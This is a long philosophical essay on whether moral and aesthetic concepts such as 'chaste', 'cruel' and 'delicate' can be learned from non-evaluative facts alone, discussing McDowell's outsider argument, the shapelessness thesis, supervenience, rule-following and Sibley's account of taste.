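# Can moral and aesthetic concepts be learned from non-evaluative natural facts alone?

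## The question and the distinctions it depends on

Metaethics is the philosophical study of what moral judgments are and whether anything makes them true. Aesthetics covers much the same questions about judgments of beauty and art. People regularly apply words such as "cruel", "kind", "wrong" and "graceful" to new cases, and they agree often enough to understand one another. Philosophers in both fields disagree about whether someone who lacks the feelings and concerns behind these words could learn where they apply solely from facts that involve no judgment of good or bad.

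Philosophers usually approach this question through an imagined observer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* uses the word "chaste" as its example. The observer might be a woman who settles in a village where people call some conduct chaste and some not. She doesn't share their sexual morality and can't see why any of this matters to them. Over ten years she fills a notebook with thousands of entries on who visits whom and when, how they dress, who is married to whom, and when the villagers use the word. Then a widow takes in a lodger, which nobody in the village has done before, and the observer has to judge from her notes whether the villagers would call it chaste.

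People often confuse three questions about the observer. The prediction question is whether she can predict what the villagers will call chaste, including in the case of the widow's arrangement. The matching question is whether any non-evaluative way of classifying conduct picks out all the chaste cases and no others. The understanding question is whether she would know what "chaste" means if she predicted perfectly.

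A "yes" to one of these questions does not imply a "yes" to the others. A matching classification might exist but be far too complicated for the observer to find. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, describes an account of "tactful" on which an outsider could in principle detect the relevant features but almost certainly never would. The observer can also predict correctly without relying on such a classification. She may learn to imagine the villagers' concerns, as anthropologists do, and predict their verdict on the lodger much as a villager would.

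Predicting how a concept is applied is also different from understanding it, according to Frank Sibley, whose work set the terms of the debate in aesthetics. In *Aesthetic Concepts*, Sibley (1959) imagines a man without taste who hides this by working out rules, through patient observation, for calling things delicate. The man often says the right thing, but Sibley denies that he has even begun to grasp what delicacy is. However, the man is also unreliable, since a slight change in an object can make his calculations wrong, so the example leaves open whether someone who never gets a case wrong would understand the concept.

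Bernard Williams described nearly the reverse situation in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). The observer he describes has no term of his own that picks out exactly the things the locals call F without relying on the interest that shapes their use of the word. The observer can still talk intelligently about "what they call F", and Williams takes this to show that he understands the word although he cannot use it himself.

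### Evaluative and neutral

An evaluative concept is one that people use to judge something good or bad in some moral or aesthetic way. A neutral feature is one that a person can describe without any evaluative word. "He wronged his clients" is an evaluation, while "he moved their money into his own account and told none of them" is an attempt at a neutral description. In Sibley's examples from the arts, anyone with normal eyes and intelligence can notice that a painting uses pale blues and greens and has kneeling figures in the foreground, but it takes taste to notice that the painting is serene or lacks balance. Taste, compassion and a sense of humor are kinds of sensibility, the capacity to feel and notice what makes an evaluative concept apply.

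Many writers draw this line with the words "descriptive" or "natural" instead, and the choice of word matters. Some philosophers hold that calling an act cruel describes it, and describes it correctly. Contrasting the evaluative with the descriptive makes their position sound confused before anyone has argued against it. Roberts adds that only language describes things, so a property such as a painting's paleness is not descriptive. Kirchin (2017), in *Thick Evaluation*, separates two uses of "descriptive" that cause much of the confusion. In one, any word that picks out part of the world is descriptive, including evaluative words. In the other, "descriptive" means free of value judgment.

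"Natural" is also the wrong word for the observer's neutral data, for different reasons. Cruelty may itself be a natural feature of acts, in which case the natural and the evaluative overlap. Philosophers also disagree about what "natural" covers. And a fact can be neither natural nor evaluative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* raises the possibility of two situations that match in every natural respect but differ in what supernatural beings did in them. If such beings existed, facts about what they did would belong among the observer's neutral data.

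Roberts therefore contrasts the evaluative with the non-evaluative. Everything is one or the other, nothing is both, and the distinction applies to features of the world as well as the contents of concepts. The word "neutral" marks this contrast. The contrast leaves open whether moral and aesthetic concepts can be learned from non-evaluative facts, whereas the alternatives tend to prejudge the question.

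The border between evaluative and non-evaluative concepts is hard to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives "honest" as a possible borderline case. Kirchin thinks the gray area is large and suggests that "macabre" and "contorted" may be evaluative, though many theorists would exclude them. Roberts remarks that someone with her kind of view will count even "suffering" as evaluative. This matters because an observer who may not use "suffering" in her descriptions will find "cruel" much harder to learn than one who may.

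Sibley distinguished what takes taste to notice from what does not. He had reason to reject "natural", "neutral" and "descriptive" as names for this distinction, since it does not separate evaluative words from non-evaluative ones. For example, "faithful" and "intelligent" are on his list of words that people seldom use aesthetically, yet both are normally words of praise.

### Thick and thin

Evaluative concepts differ in how much they convey about their objects. Kirchin compares hearing that Maddy is bad with hearing that she is wicked. We learn almost nothing about how she behaves from "bad" and somewhat more from "wicked", though wickedness takes many forms. Roberts makes the same comparison with reviews of a film of *Brideshead Revisited*, which one could call bad or, as a newspaper critic did, dull and perfunctory. Good, bad, right and wrong are thin concepts, general verdicts with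 little description in them. Wicked, cruel, tactful, dull and gaudy are thick concepts, which evaluate a thing and also give some idea of what it is like. Williams introduced the term "thick" for ethical concepts that guide action and whose correct use depends on how the world is.

The observer seems more likely to learn thick concepts, such as selfishness, than thin ones, such as goodness. Almost anything can be good, but a selfish act must involve the agent putting himself ahead of others in some way, which gives her something to look for. That doesn't yet give her a rule for identifying selfish acts. A man who takes the last seat on a train has put himself first, but whether he was selfish depends on who else was standing and what he knew about them.

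Philosophers disagree about whether thick and thin concepts differ in kind or only in degree. Roberts thinks that someone with the view she describes will probably say they differ only in degree. "Right" may be a little thicker than "good", since perhaps only actions can be right, and "cruel" and "tactful" are much thicker than either.

### Extension and meaning

The extension of a concept is all the actual and possible things to which it correctly applies. The extension of "cruel" includes cruel acts that nobody has committed, and the extension of "graceful" includes dances that nobody has danced. The meaning of a word is what a person grasps when she understands it. Two expressions can have the same extension but different meanings. The standard example is "water" and "H2O", which apply to the same stuff, but chemists had to discover this and could not have learned it by reflecting on the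 word "water".

Value words could work the same way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the possibility that "chaste" applies to exactly the same things as some neutral description, although neither meaning contains the other. If so, the answer to the matching question is yes, yet a villager could fully understand "chaste" without ever having heard the neutral description. Sibley's remarks on glassware provide a small-scale example in aesthetics. Other things being equal, thinner glass is more delicate, so a man with calipers could arrange wineglasses in much the same order as a connoisseur. But Sibley would hesitate to say he had any real notion of delicacy until he could recognize it in things for which he had no rule.

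Extension also differs from usage. The villagers sometimes call a man unchaste because they believe a false rumor. An observer who wants to predict what they will say has to predict such mistakes too, but if she wants to find the extension, she has to discount them. To do that, she needs some idea of what counts as a mistake by the villagers' own standards, and a record of who said what does not by itself show which statements are mistaken.

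### Supervenience

Nearly everyone in the debate accepts supervenience, the principle that two things cannot differ in value without differing in some neutral feature. Väyrynen (2016) treats it as holding for moral, aesthetic and prudential value.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's moral example is a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. It seems that no other act could be right if it matched this one in how much he took and how, the trust his customers placed in him, what he did with the money and everything that followed. For aesthetics, its *Supervenience* (2005) describes a forger who copies El Greco's *A View of Toledo* down to the last molecule. The copy must have the same arrangement of colors and shapes. Whether it must be equally beautiful is more controversial, but a critic who thinks the original is more beautiful because El Greco painted it can still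 accept that any aesthetic difference requires a non-evaluative one, since who painted each canvas is a non-evaluative difference.

Two things that are alike in every non-evaluative respect must therefore be alike in value, but this implies nothing about things that differ in some non-evaluative respect. Suppose three acts are cruel: a guard keeps water from a prisoner, a girl reads a classmate's diary aloud at lunch, and a son leaves his dying father's letters unopened. An exact duplicate of any of these acts, circumstances included, must also be cruel. But the three acts need not share any non-evaluative feature that distinguishes cruel acts from other acts.

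Supervenience is a weak principle. Suppose that acts had only ten neutral features, each present or absent. There would be 1,024 profiles, and supervenience would require only that all acts with the same profile receive the same verdict. Someone could satisfy it by tossing a coin for each profile to decide between "cruel" and "not cruel". A student who had memorized 900 of those verdicts could do no better than chance on the other 124. Real value words are not like this, since insiders, the people who use a word and share the concerns behind it, agree about new cases. The dispute is over what guides them when they agree. John McDowell, whose argument Roberts reconstructs, argued from supervenience itself that however long the list of things to which a value word applies, there may be no way to group just those things in neutral terms.

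In the coin-toss example, the list of all the profiles marked "cruel" is a neutral classification of a sort, so the matching question must also require that the items on the list have something in common. Some philosophers think the list is enough. Frank Jackson argued from supervenience that moral properties are themselves descriptive. Majors, in *Moral Discourse and Descriptive Properties*, replies that this step breaks well-established constraints on what can count as a natural kind, and Roberts agrees that anyone who denies a neutral pattern must also deny that a long series of descriptions joined by "or" amounts to a property.

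It is also hard to say how much of an act's surroundings its twin has to share. Interrupting a speaker is usually rude, but in one of Roberts's examples it can be tactful if it saves him from a blunder he is about to make. A twin of that interruption therefore has to include what he was about to say. Roberts argues that if tactful acts have no neutral pattern, only the entire world is sure to include everything relevant. Supervenience would then hold between whole possible worlds, which is little use to someone who has only recorded single acts.

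### The main answers and what depends on them

McDowell holds that the acts an evaluative concept covers may have nothing in common that can be stated in neutral terms (the shapelessness thesis), which would leave an outsider who sees only neutral features with no pattern to learn. Sibley holds that no neutral description of a thing, however full, establishes that it is graceful or delicate. Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith reply that people learn value words from a limited number of examples, so there must be a natural pattern for them to learn. R. M. Hare's two-component analysis splits a concept such as tactful into a description and a separate evaluation, and on his view an outsider could learn to apply the description alone. Other philosophers agree that neutral patterns are hard to find but do not think this is peculiar to value, because many ordinary concepts are also hard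 to define in simpler terms. Those who think value concepts are response-dependent, meaning that their correct application depends on how suitable people respond, look for the pattern in human reactions, which an observer can study like anything else.

The answer bears first on whether a value judgment divides into a fact and an attitude. Non-cognitivists hold that value judgments mainly express attitudes and do not describe facts. In the version McDowell attacked, a villager who calls an act chaste has noticed some neutral feature of it and approves of the act for that reason. If chaste acts share no neutral feature, the villager has no such feature to notice. Roberts cautions that this argument refutes only analyses whose descriptive part must apply to exactly the same things as the value word, and she sets out others that it does not refute. Even a concept that could not be divided in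 any of these ways would not prove that there are facts about value. Roberts sees no obstacle to accepting such a concept and being an error theorist, someone who thinks that our value judgments are meant to describe facts but that no such facts exist.

Whether moral rules can be stated is also at issue. If some neutral classification matched "wrong" and were short enough to write down, a person with no moral feeling could apply the resulting rule correctly. Particularists think that true general principles of this kind cannot capture morality. They can still accept supervenience. McNaughton and Rawling (2003), in *Naturalism and Normativity*, point out that even Jonathan Dancy, a radical particularist, accepts that exact natural duplicates share their moral properties. Roberts argues that anyone who takes thick concepts to be indivisible must also be a particularist about them. Such a person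 can still accept a rough guide, for instance that tact has something to do with concern for other people's feelings, and judge case by case which acts are tactful.

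## The argument that an outsider could not predict how value words apply

Someone who judges case by case which acts are tactful relies on her own sense of tact. In *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981), John McDowell imagines an outsider who lacks this kind of sense. She observes which acts the members of a close-knit community count as examples of a virtue they admire, but she neither shares their admiration nor tries to make sense of it. McDowell doubts that she could learn to predict which new acts they would count as examples of the virtue.

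This passage is the usual source for a well-known argument against splitting a value concept into a neutral feature and an attitude toward that feature:

1. If a value concept splits into a neutral feature and an attitude, an outsider could master its extension by attending to the neutral feature alone.
2. With at least some value concepts, an outsider could not do this.
3. So at least some value concepts do not split into a neutral feature and an attitude.

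On the account McDowell attacks, the neutral feature alone determines which acts the villagers call chaste, and those acts have it whether or not anyone cares about it. So a woman who does not care about the feature should still be able to recognize it from case to case, just as someone who dislikes red can still pick out red cars.

McDowell allows that someone might predict the villagers' verdicts without admiring chastity herself, but he finds it hard to believe that she could do so without trying to see what they admire in it. An anthropologist who learns to imagine the villagers' concerns is not a counterexample, because she is no longer an outsider in his sense. He does little more to support the claim that a true outsider would fail than ask whether it is plausible that someone can always single out the neutral feature. Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*,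 calls the story an intuition pump, a thought experiment that makes one answer feel right.

The conclusion does not yet refute non-cognitivism, since a non-cognitivist might agree that some value concepts do not split. McDowell replies that she would then struggle to treat value judgments as judgments at all. She thinks the world contains only neutral features, so if the villagers track none of these when they say "chaste", their use of the word starts to look like what McDowell calls "a kind of sounding off". A. J. Ayer accepted something close to this in the 1930s, when he called moral concepts pseudo-concepts. Most later non-cognitivists do not want to follow him, because they think moral judgments can be correct or mistaken. Blomberg still finds the argument remarkably weak for one that philosophers cite so often. Some non-cognitivists, including Simon Blackburn, deny that a genuine concept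 has to track a neutral kind.

Supervenience leaves room for value concepts whose instances share no neutral pattern, so it does not guarantee that the outsider will succeed if she observes carefully enough. Väyrynen notes in *Shapelessness in Context* that McDowell claims only to be removing a "prejudice" against this possibility and gives no positive argument that value concepts are in fact like this. Roberts reads McDowell the same way and adds that nobody has a decisive argument on the other side either.

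### Following a rule

The prejudice also comes from assuming that if the acts a community calls chaste share no neutral feature, its members cannot be applying one concept to all of them. To weaken this assumption, McDowell turns to Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of what it is to follow a rule.

In Wittgenstein's example, a teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on correctly up to 1000. Then he writes 1004, 1008, 1012, and he cannot see why the teacher objects, because he thinks he is doing the same thing as before. His steps up to 1000 fit the rule "add 2", but they fit "add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that" equally well, along with endlessly many other rules. Croom, in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*, gives a parallel case in which a child has only ever added numbers below 57. His answers all fit ordinary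 addition, but they also fit a rule on which any sum involving a larger number comes to 7.

McDowell concludes that a mental state that settles what an ordinary pupil writes next is "an idle intervening step" in explaining why we expect him to write 1002. The pupil cannot have run through the whole series in his mind, because it has no end. If he has in mind a few examples followed by "and so on", the phrase will help him only if he already knows what counts as going on in the same way. If he has a further rule for interpreting "and so on", he needs to know how to apply that too. Dodd (2023), in *Rails Invisibly Laid to Infinity*, attributes a plainer explanation to Wittgenstein. People share a nature and a training, and to anyone with that background 1002 simply counts as carrying on, and the alternatives do not occur to them.

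If even adding 2 depends on a trained sense of how to go on, then needing a trained sense to apply "chaste" to new cases is no objection to the concept. The villagers may be applying a single concept even if nobody without their upbringing could see what makes a new case the same as the last. This answers the charge that they are merely voicing their reactions, but it gives no reason to think that an outsider would fail to predict how they apply the word.

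Gerald Lang objected that Wittgenstein's point does not advance the moral debate, because it holds for every word, including "square" and "plus", and so cannot reveal anything peculiar to value words. Lang also saw that it undermines McDowell's own argument, which requires that the outsider would succeed if there were a neutral feature for her to follow. Blomberg explains why. Even if the outsider knew that the villagers had so far applied "chaste" to a single neutral kind, their past use would not fix their future use, and she might go wrong at the next case. Her failure would therefore not be evidence that there was no neutral kind.

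Croom answers on McDowell's behalf that, if value concepts split, the outsider should be able to succeed in principle, but Lang doubts that. A better defense for McDowell is that the outsider, unlike the odd pupil, carries on with concepts such as number, color and marriage just as the villagers do. If "chaste" followed some neutral feature of who lives with whom, her ordinary training would let her apply the word to the next case. On this defense, though, the number series does not help show that she would fail. McDowell still has to show that "chaste" follows no neutral feature.

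Dodd draws a distinction that weakens the support further. Training explains how people manage to follow a rule, but he denies that it explains what makes a step correct. He criticizes McDowell for suggesting, in a 1984 paper, that the correctness of writing 1002 depends partly on us. If Dodd is right, the correct use of "cruel" might follow a neutral pattern even if people need a moral upbringing to recognize cruelty.

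### From new cases to shapelessness

The claim that the outsider would fail must therefore rest on examples. Margaret Little's examples concern cruelty. Kicking a dog can be cruel, and so can teasing someone or leaving someone out of an invitation, but a spinal tap, in which a doctor pushes a needle into a patient's lower back, normally is not. An outsider who knew of these four acts might guess that cruel acts cause physical pain, but the teasing and the missing invitation do not, and the spinal tap does. If she counts distress of any kind, her rule covers the teasing and the invitation, but it may also cover the spinal tap, which may distress the patient too. She could require that the agent wants to cause the distress. That excludes the doctor, but it also excludes a host who leaves out his lonely neighbor because he never thinks of her, and it includes a lawyer who sets out to rattle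 a lying witness.

She could try making an exception for pain that someone causes for the sake of the victim's health. That would cover the doctor, but not a surgeon who takes bone marrow from a donor, because the surgeon leaves the donor sore for the sake of someone else's health. An exception for pain caused for a good enough reason would cover the doctor, the surgeon and the lawyer. But to apply it, she would have to judge which reasons are good enough, and an outsider has only neutral features to work with.

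Courage raises the same difficulty. Croom considers the description "strength and determination in the face of conflict" and imagines someone who is trying to read in a hospital room full of crying babies and slaps each one to silence it. This person shows strength and determination, but there is nothing courageous about the slapping.

Examples like these rule out simple neutral definitions, but a few acts cannot show that a more complicated definition would fail. Kirchin offers a case meant to show what happens as the definition gets longer. It might be cruel to refuse a small child the chocolate she desperately wants, but it can be kind if her teeth are at risk. If someone has just hurt her feelings and she needs comforting, it may be kinder to share the chocolate in spite of her teeth. It may even be kind to give her more than is fair to the other children, if nothing else will stop her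 crying and she will not learn bad habits from it.

Kirchin pictures the outsider's notes as a long list of alternatives. An act is kind if it has features *a*, *b* and *c*, or *b*, *c* and *d*, or *e*, *f* and *g*, and so on through every case she has seen. Then she meets an act that has *a*, *b* and *c* but also a new feature, *x*, which makes it cruel. Her list doesn't include *x*, so she calls the act kind. She can add *x* to the list, but the next act may have another new feature. This is outrunning, where new correct uses of a value concept go beyond any neutral list drawn up from past uses.

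Roberts explains how the outsider's failure leads to the shapelessness thesis. She uses the "shape" of a concept to mean what all the things it applies to really have in common. Kind acts have in common that they are kind. If no neutral similarity unites them as well, an outsider who looks for one will not find it, and the thesis explains the outsider's failure. The thesis is also about more than a missing word. Someone could coin a new word for exactly the acts that people call kind, but McDowell suggests that people might be able to learn it only by relying on a grasp of "kind".

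The argument is an inference to the best explanation, and there are other possible explanations. The outsider would also fail if kind acts had a neutral pattern too complex for language or thought, and Väyrynen stresses that the shapelessness thesis would then be false. He also argues that outrunning is common among words that have nothing to do with value, which would make it poor evidence of anything special about value.

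### Two readings of the shapelessness thesis

Philosophers who call value concepts shapeless may be making a weak claim or a strong one. On the weak reading, no neutral similarity is part of what a value word means, so a person can understand "cruel" without knowing any neutral rule for it. On the strong reading, no neutral similarity unites cruel acts, so even the best moral theory would not find one.

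Hedonism illustrates how the weak reading can be true while the strong reading is false. Suppose all and only intrinsically good things are pleasant, and "pleasant" is a neutral word. People who reject hedonism still understand the word "good", so pleasantness is not part of its meaning, and the weak reading is true of "good". The strong reading is false because the good things share a neutral feature. Even philosophers who deny that goodness is a natural property can accept this possibility. Väyrynen notes that G. E. Moore allowed that all good things might share some further feature, though he insisted that this feature was not goodness itself.

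McDowell writes that seeing why certain things belong together may require "understanding" the value word. If he means grasping the word's meaning, he has stated only the weak reading. But two people who both grasp the meaning of "cruel" can disagree over whether it was cruel to forget the neighbor, so grasping the meaning is not enough to know the word's extension. Alexander Miller and Lang both accuse McDowell of sliding between the two readings. Reflection on rules and meanings might show that nobody can read a neutral pattern off the meaning of "cruel", but it cannot show that no pattern exists. Miller also points out, in Kirchin's summary, that non-cognitivists never claimed that reflection on a concept would reveal its neutral pattern. They expect that finding the pattern will take empirical research and substantive thinking about value, and no a priori argument can show that this will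 fail.

Kirchin replies that Miller overlooks a more modest claim. McDowell's supporters can say that familiar examples make it unlikely that anyone will find a pattern, without having to prove in advance that there is none. This is a fair reply to Miller, but the argument then depends entirely on how much the examples show.

The weak reading is enough to refute Hare, who held that a neutral classification is part of a value word's meaning, but McDowell needs the strong reading against J. L. Mackie and Blackburn. Mackie, whom Roberts identifies as McDowell's other target, thought that people project values onto a world that contains none. On Roberts's account, Mackie held that a neutral classification must correspond to each value word but is not part of its meaning. Blackburn holds that telling which moral quality an act has requires moral standards, not just knowledge of what the words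 mean, and that people with bad standards need not be confused about those meanings.

An argument against reductive naturalism also needs the stronger reading. Reductive naturalists hold that a property such as goodness is identical with one we can also name in neutral terms, much as water is identical with H2O. Many of them present this identity as a discovery, so it is no objection to their view that the meaning of "good" does not reveal it. Particularists often claim that a neutral feature that counts in favor of one act may count for nothing in another, or even count against it. This claim is about reasons, not words, so the weak reading does not support it. In *Shapelessness and predication*, Tsu treats particularism as dependent on the shapelessness thesis and thinks there is some good reason to believe the thesis.

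If only the weak reading is true, the observer in the village will not find a neutral rule by analyzing what "chaste" means, but she might still find one by studying the acts. The strong reading rules out any such rule, but it is much harder to support. The boldest conclusion Väyrynen has seen anyone explicitly defend is that value concepts are shapeless for all we know, and he responds that it is also possible, for all we know, that they are not.

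### Would the outsider fail?

The outsider's chances depend on what she may record. If she may record only how people's limbs move, a spinal tap will look much like a stabbing. She would surely fail to learn "cruel", but she would also fail to learn "looking for his keys", so we could conclude nothing about value from her failure. If she may also record what people intend, believe and feel, she can note that the doctor wants to find out what is wrong with the patient, and her chances are much better. Kirchin mentions limb movements, intentions and subatomic structure as possible levels of description. He says that writers on the subject usually don't consider which level to use and presume that she would fail at any of them. He accepts this presumption himself, though he concedes that a fuller treatment might examine it.

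Richer descriptions can also include evaluation. Kirchin objects that "having concern for others", as a neutral description of kindness, is too loose, since it would also cover bravery and even cruel torture. If the phrase instead means the right sort of concern, it is already an evaluation and the outsider cannot use it.

Kirchin points out that if there were only a limited number of ways for an act to be kind, even 20,005, a diligent outsider could in principle list them all. Those who appeal to outrunning have never wanted to rest their case on the limits of human intelligence, so he thinks they must claim that there are infinitely many ways of being kind. Infinitely many kind acts would not be enough, since there are also infinitely many lines but presumably only a limited number of ways of being a line. If there were infinitely many ways of being kind, an insider able to write an endless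 list could still translate her understanding of kindness into neutral terms, case by case, but an outsider with the same ability could complete the list only by luck.

However, an outsider can extrapolate from cases as well as list them. There are infinitely many even numbers, yet a child learns to recognize them from a few examples. A finite set of possibilities can also be too large for any real observer to record more than a few of them. She can predict the rest only if the verdicts follow some simpler pattern, and the two sides disagree about whether they do.

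The only evidence Kirchin can find for infinitely many ways of being kind is cases like the chocolate. Each step in that case shows that one more feature can reverse a verdict. To conclude that this could go on forever, he argues, one must already suspect that neutral terms cannot capture kindness, so the argument is circular. The weaker claim that the reversals would *probably* go on relies on the same suspicion. People impressed by how often scientists have found unity beneath varied phenomena may expect them to stop.

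Hare thought that the outsider would succeed. He imagined a hard-bitten person who can recognize the qualities that others call kind without esteeming them himself. When he meets someone with very similar qualities, he can predict that others will call them kind too. Blomberg objects that Hare assumes that "kind" already has a neutral sense, which is the point at issue. Similarity may also help less than Hare supposes, since two refusals of chocolate can differ in a single respect and only one of them be cruel. Hare's man also relies on his confidence about what other people will esteem, whereas McDowell's outsider does not try to understand their esteem.

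Kirchin examined the argument at length in a 2010 article. In *Thick Evaluation* he says that his views have not changed significantly, but he now emphasizes that the argument is not wholly convincing. He still sees merit in a version about confidence. An outsider who classifies every new act in a test correctly still cannot tell whether she has found the right pattern, because the next act may have a feature that is not on her list. Ordinary speakers seldom have this doubt. They confidently call acts kind or unkind, even in most new situations. Kirchin finds their confidence hard to understand if they are following a neutral pattern that they could not identify as the pattern of kindness.

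But speakers might follow a neutral pattern without being able to state it, just as they follow rules of grammar that they could not write down. Kirchin acknowledges that he cannot rule this out. He suggests that many cases like the chocolate one might shift the burden of proof onto those who believe in a neutral pattern, though he doubts that this would persuade them. They can even treat the confidence of ordinary speakers as a sign that there is such a pattern. He therefore looks instead for an argument against the assumption that evaluation and description are separate.

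## The argument that no neutral description settles an aesthetic judgment

In *Aesthetic Concepts*, published more than twenty years before McDowell wrote about his outsider, Frank Sibley denied that neutral rules govern aesthetic words. He asks what a person may conclude from a description of a vase she hasn't seen, not whether an outsider could predict what other people will call delicate. He argues that however fully someone describes the vase's color, shape and thickness, the description never obliges her to agree that it is delicate.

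His claim covers words that require taste to apply. By taste he means an ability to notice, for example, that the characters in a novel never come to life, not a person's likes and dislikes. Nearly everyone has some taste, and people use it on faces, gardens and furniture as well as on art. But someone with good eyesight may still lack the taste to see that a dancer is graceful.

The aesthetic qualities he fails to see still depend on features he can see. A drawing may be delicate because of its pastel shades and curving lines, and it is fair to ask someone who calls it delicate what makes it so. A good critic can often answer when the rest of us can't. To show that such features are never sufficient, Sibley compares "delicate" with words whose application neutral features do settle.

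### From "square" to "delicate"

A figure is square if and only if it has four equal sides and four right angles. Few people would expect all delicate things to share a set of neutral features in this way. A vase may be delicate because its walls are thin, a drawing because its lines are faint, and a tune because it is quiet and moves by small steps.

The conditions for applying "intelligent" are looser. Some intelligent people are good at chess, some follow complicated instructions easily, and some are good at marshaling evidence. The list of relevant abilities is open-ended, and no particular one is required. But being good at chess can only count toward intelligence, and a person with enough of these abilities is undeniably intelligent.

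A long enough list of the right features can establish that someone is intelligent, but Sibley argues that no such list can establish that a vase is delicate. He agrees that pale pink color, gentle curves, light mottling and thinness are typical of delicate things, and that it would be odd to call a vase delicate because its colors are intense. But the same features are typical of insipid, anemic or washed-out things. A vase with all of them may be insipid, and making it paler still may only make it worse. He makes the same point about painters, noting that a failed picture in the manner of Degas may be closer in line and color to a successful one than either is to a good Fragonard.

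The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described concepts that apply unless something defeats them. An offer and an acceptance make a contract unless there was fraud, duress or lunacy. Nobody can list every possible defeater in advance, but once we know a case has none, offer and acceptance are enough. Sibley thinks "delicate" doesn't work this way. A vase could be pink, curved and thin, with no sharp angles, heavy base or bright patches, and still not be delicate. Its only fault might be that it is insipid, and "insipid" can't go on a list of neutral defeaters because seeing that something is insipid takes taste.

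Sibley does accept that neutral facts can rule out an aesthetic word. If a painting consists only of one or two bars of very pale blue and gray on a pale fawn ground, it can't be garish, and anyone who thought it might be wouldn't understand the word. A squat vase with walls two inches thick and orange and black stripes all over it is presumably not delicate. The description has to cover the whole object, since a painting can be garish even if much of its color is pale. Someone who knew all these negative conditions could rule out many vases as not delicate, but couldn't use the conditions to tell the delicate ones from the insipid ones.

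By supervenience, an insipid vase must differ from a delicate one in some neutral way, which a description might have left out. Sibley replies that a richer vocabulary for shades and curves still wouldn't settle the judgment, and neither would a sample of every shade. The pale color that makes one picture delicate can spoil another, and a thing is graceful because of its particular curve in its particular setting. This shows that a single feature has no fixed effect, but it doesn't show that combinations of features follow no rule. In chess, for example, fixed rules determine who wins, even though the same knight move can win one game and lose another.

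Sibley's other evidence is that when someone explains what makes an object we haven't seen graceful, we can always wonder whether it really is. This is good evidence that the meaning of "graceful" doesn't include a neutral rule for applying the word, but much weaker evidence that nobody could discover such a rule by studying graceful things.

### The man who works by rules

Someone without taste might hide this by working out rules for inferring aesthetic qualities from neutral descriptions. He would often be right, but he could never justifiably conclude more than that an object is very possibly delicate.

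Sibley contrasts him with someone who works out rules for "lazy" or "contract". If those rules led her to the right answer reasonably often, she would have begun to grasp the concept. As a test, Sibley suggests telling the man that some object is delicate when it isn't and inventing reasons why. He wouldn't catch us unless we broke one of the negative conditions. If we tried the same trick with "intelligent", he could often find something in our story that didn't fit.

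Sibley holds that even when the man is right, he is not exercising taste as other people do, because he has guessed that the object is delicate, while they have seen that it is. He also has no more reason of his own to choose delicate things than a deaf man has to avoid noisy places. If everyone were like him, nobody would have any use for the word "delicate".

Eddy Zemach agreed that such a man would never grasp what "delicate" means but thought nobody would find him out. According to Kulka's *Why Aesthetic Value Judgements Cannot Be Justified*, Zemach compared him to a color-blind physicist, who can't see red but can identify red objects by measuring the light they reflect. Kulka replies that this assumes what Zemach has to prove, which is that delicate objects have something measurable in common, as red ones do. He presents three well-balanced paintings, a Venetian scene by Gentile Bellini,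 a portrait by Alexej von Jawlensky and a still life by Georges Braque, and says they share nothing except their balance.

That doesn't follow, because the three paintings differ in subject and style but might still share something in how their large and small shapes are arranged around the center. Kulka adds that every work of art is unique, but so is every face, and we can still say what faces have in common. Kulka hasn't ruled out a pattern for the man to find, though Zemach hasn't shown that there is one.

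The physicist also needed help, because someone first had to see colors and match them with measurements to find out which wavelengths go with red, as Dorsch (2013) points out in *Non-Inferentialism about Justification*. Similarly, the man's rules depend on people with taste, who told him which of his samples were delicate. He can still count as having learned to predict, since the observer in the village also starts from a record of what the villagers call chaste, but he hasn't worked from neutral features alone.

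### How a critic supports a judgment

According to Sibley, critics mention a picture's neutral features to get other people to see its liveliness for themselves, even if those features never settle whether it is lively. A critic may point to some flecks of color, or remark that the ploughman in Bruegel's picture of Icarus keeps working without noticing the fall. She may ask how flat the picture would have looked if the painter had made that yellow lighter. She may also call the drawing nervous, compare the canvas to a fire, repeat herself or sweep her arm through the air. If none of this works, she may conclude that her listener lacks sensitivity. Arnold Isenberg had already described critics' remarks as "directions for perceiving", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of the Aesthetic* (2009).

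Adults teach children aesthetic words in much the same way, and here Sibley comes closest to asking whether someone could learn them from neutral facts alone. When a child skips and claps to music, adults can tell her the music is jolly. Sunsets and roses catch her eye more readily than grass does, so adults start with those when they teach her "lovely" and "pretty". Sibley says the training would fail without these natural responses. But he is describing how people in fact learn the words, and someone without the responses might find another way to apply them.

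Dorsch objects that directing someone's attention is not the same as supporting a judgment. If you doubt that a painting is gaudy and I point to its color scheme, I seem to be giving you a reason to believe me. We don't normally ask people to support "it's red" by describing the object's surface. Dorsch thinks an account that treats neutral features as evidence is more promising, even though people usually see that something is gaudy without conscious reasoning. Similarly, a strong chess player can recognize a good move at once because she has reasoned through many similar positions.

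If taste worked like the chess player's skill, connoisseurs might be relying on neutral conditions that they no longer notice. But they would first have had to reach such judgments by explicit reasoning, and the children Sibley describes don't seem to do that. Despite this objection, Dorsch agrees with Sibley that, apart from a few special cases, we can infer an aesthetic quality from neutral features only when an object exactly matches one whose aesthetic qualities we already know.

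Sibley accepts some general principles in aesthetics. *Aesthetic and Non‐Aesthetic* (Sibley 2001, first published in 1965) separates judgments that a thing is graceful or balanced from verdicts, which are purely evaluative. Elsewhere he argues that qualities such as grace, balance and comedy generally count toward a work's being good, although comic elements, for example, may make a particular work worse. On his view, then, an outsider's main difficulty comes before the verdict, in telling which works are graceful. If she could do that, she would have a general reason to think well of them.

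### Whether taste marks off a class of words

Ted Cohen attacked the distinction between words that take taste to apply and words that don't. He argued that nobody can sort words this way, because people with no special sensitivity often apply words such as "graceful" correctly. Zemach also objected that the distinction is circular, because Sibley explains aesthetic words as those that take taste to apply, and explains taste only as the ability to apply them.

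Kulka answers that Sibley never set out to define aesthetic words. Sibley gives examples, and most readers can see what they have in common well enough to add more. Sibley also allows that it takes very little taste to call reds and yellows warm or a bright picture lively, but many people who can do this couldn't pick out the picture that is really vibrant.

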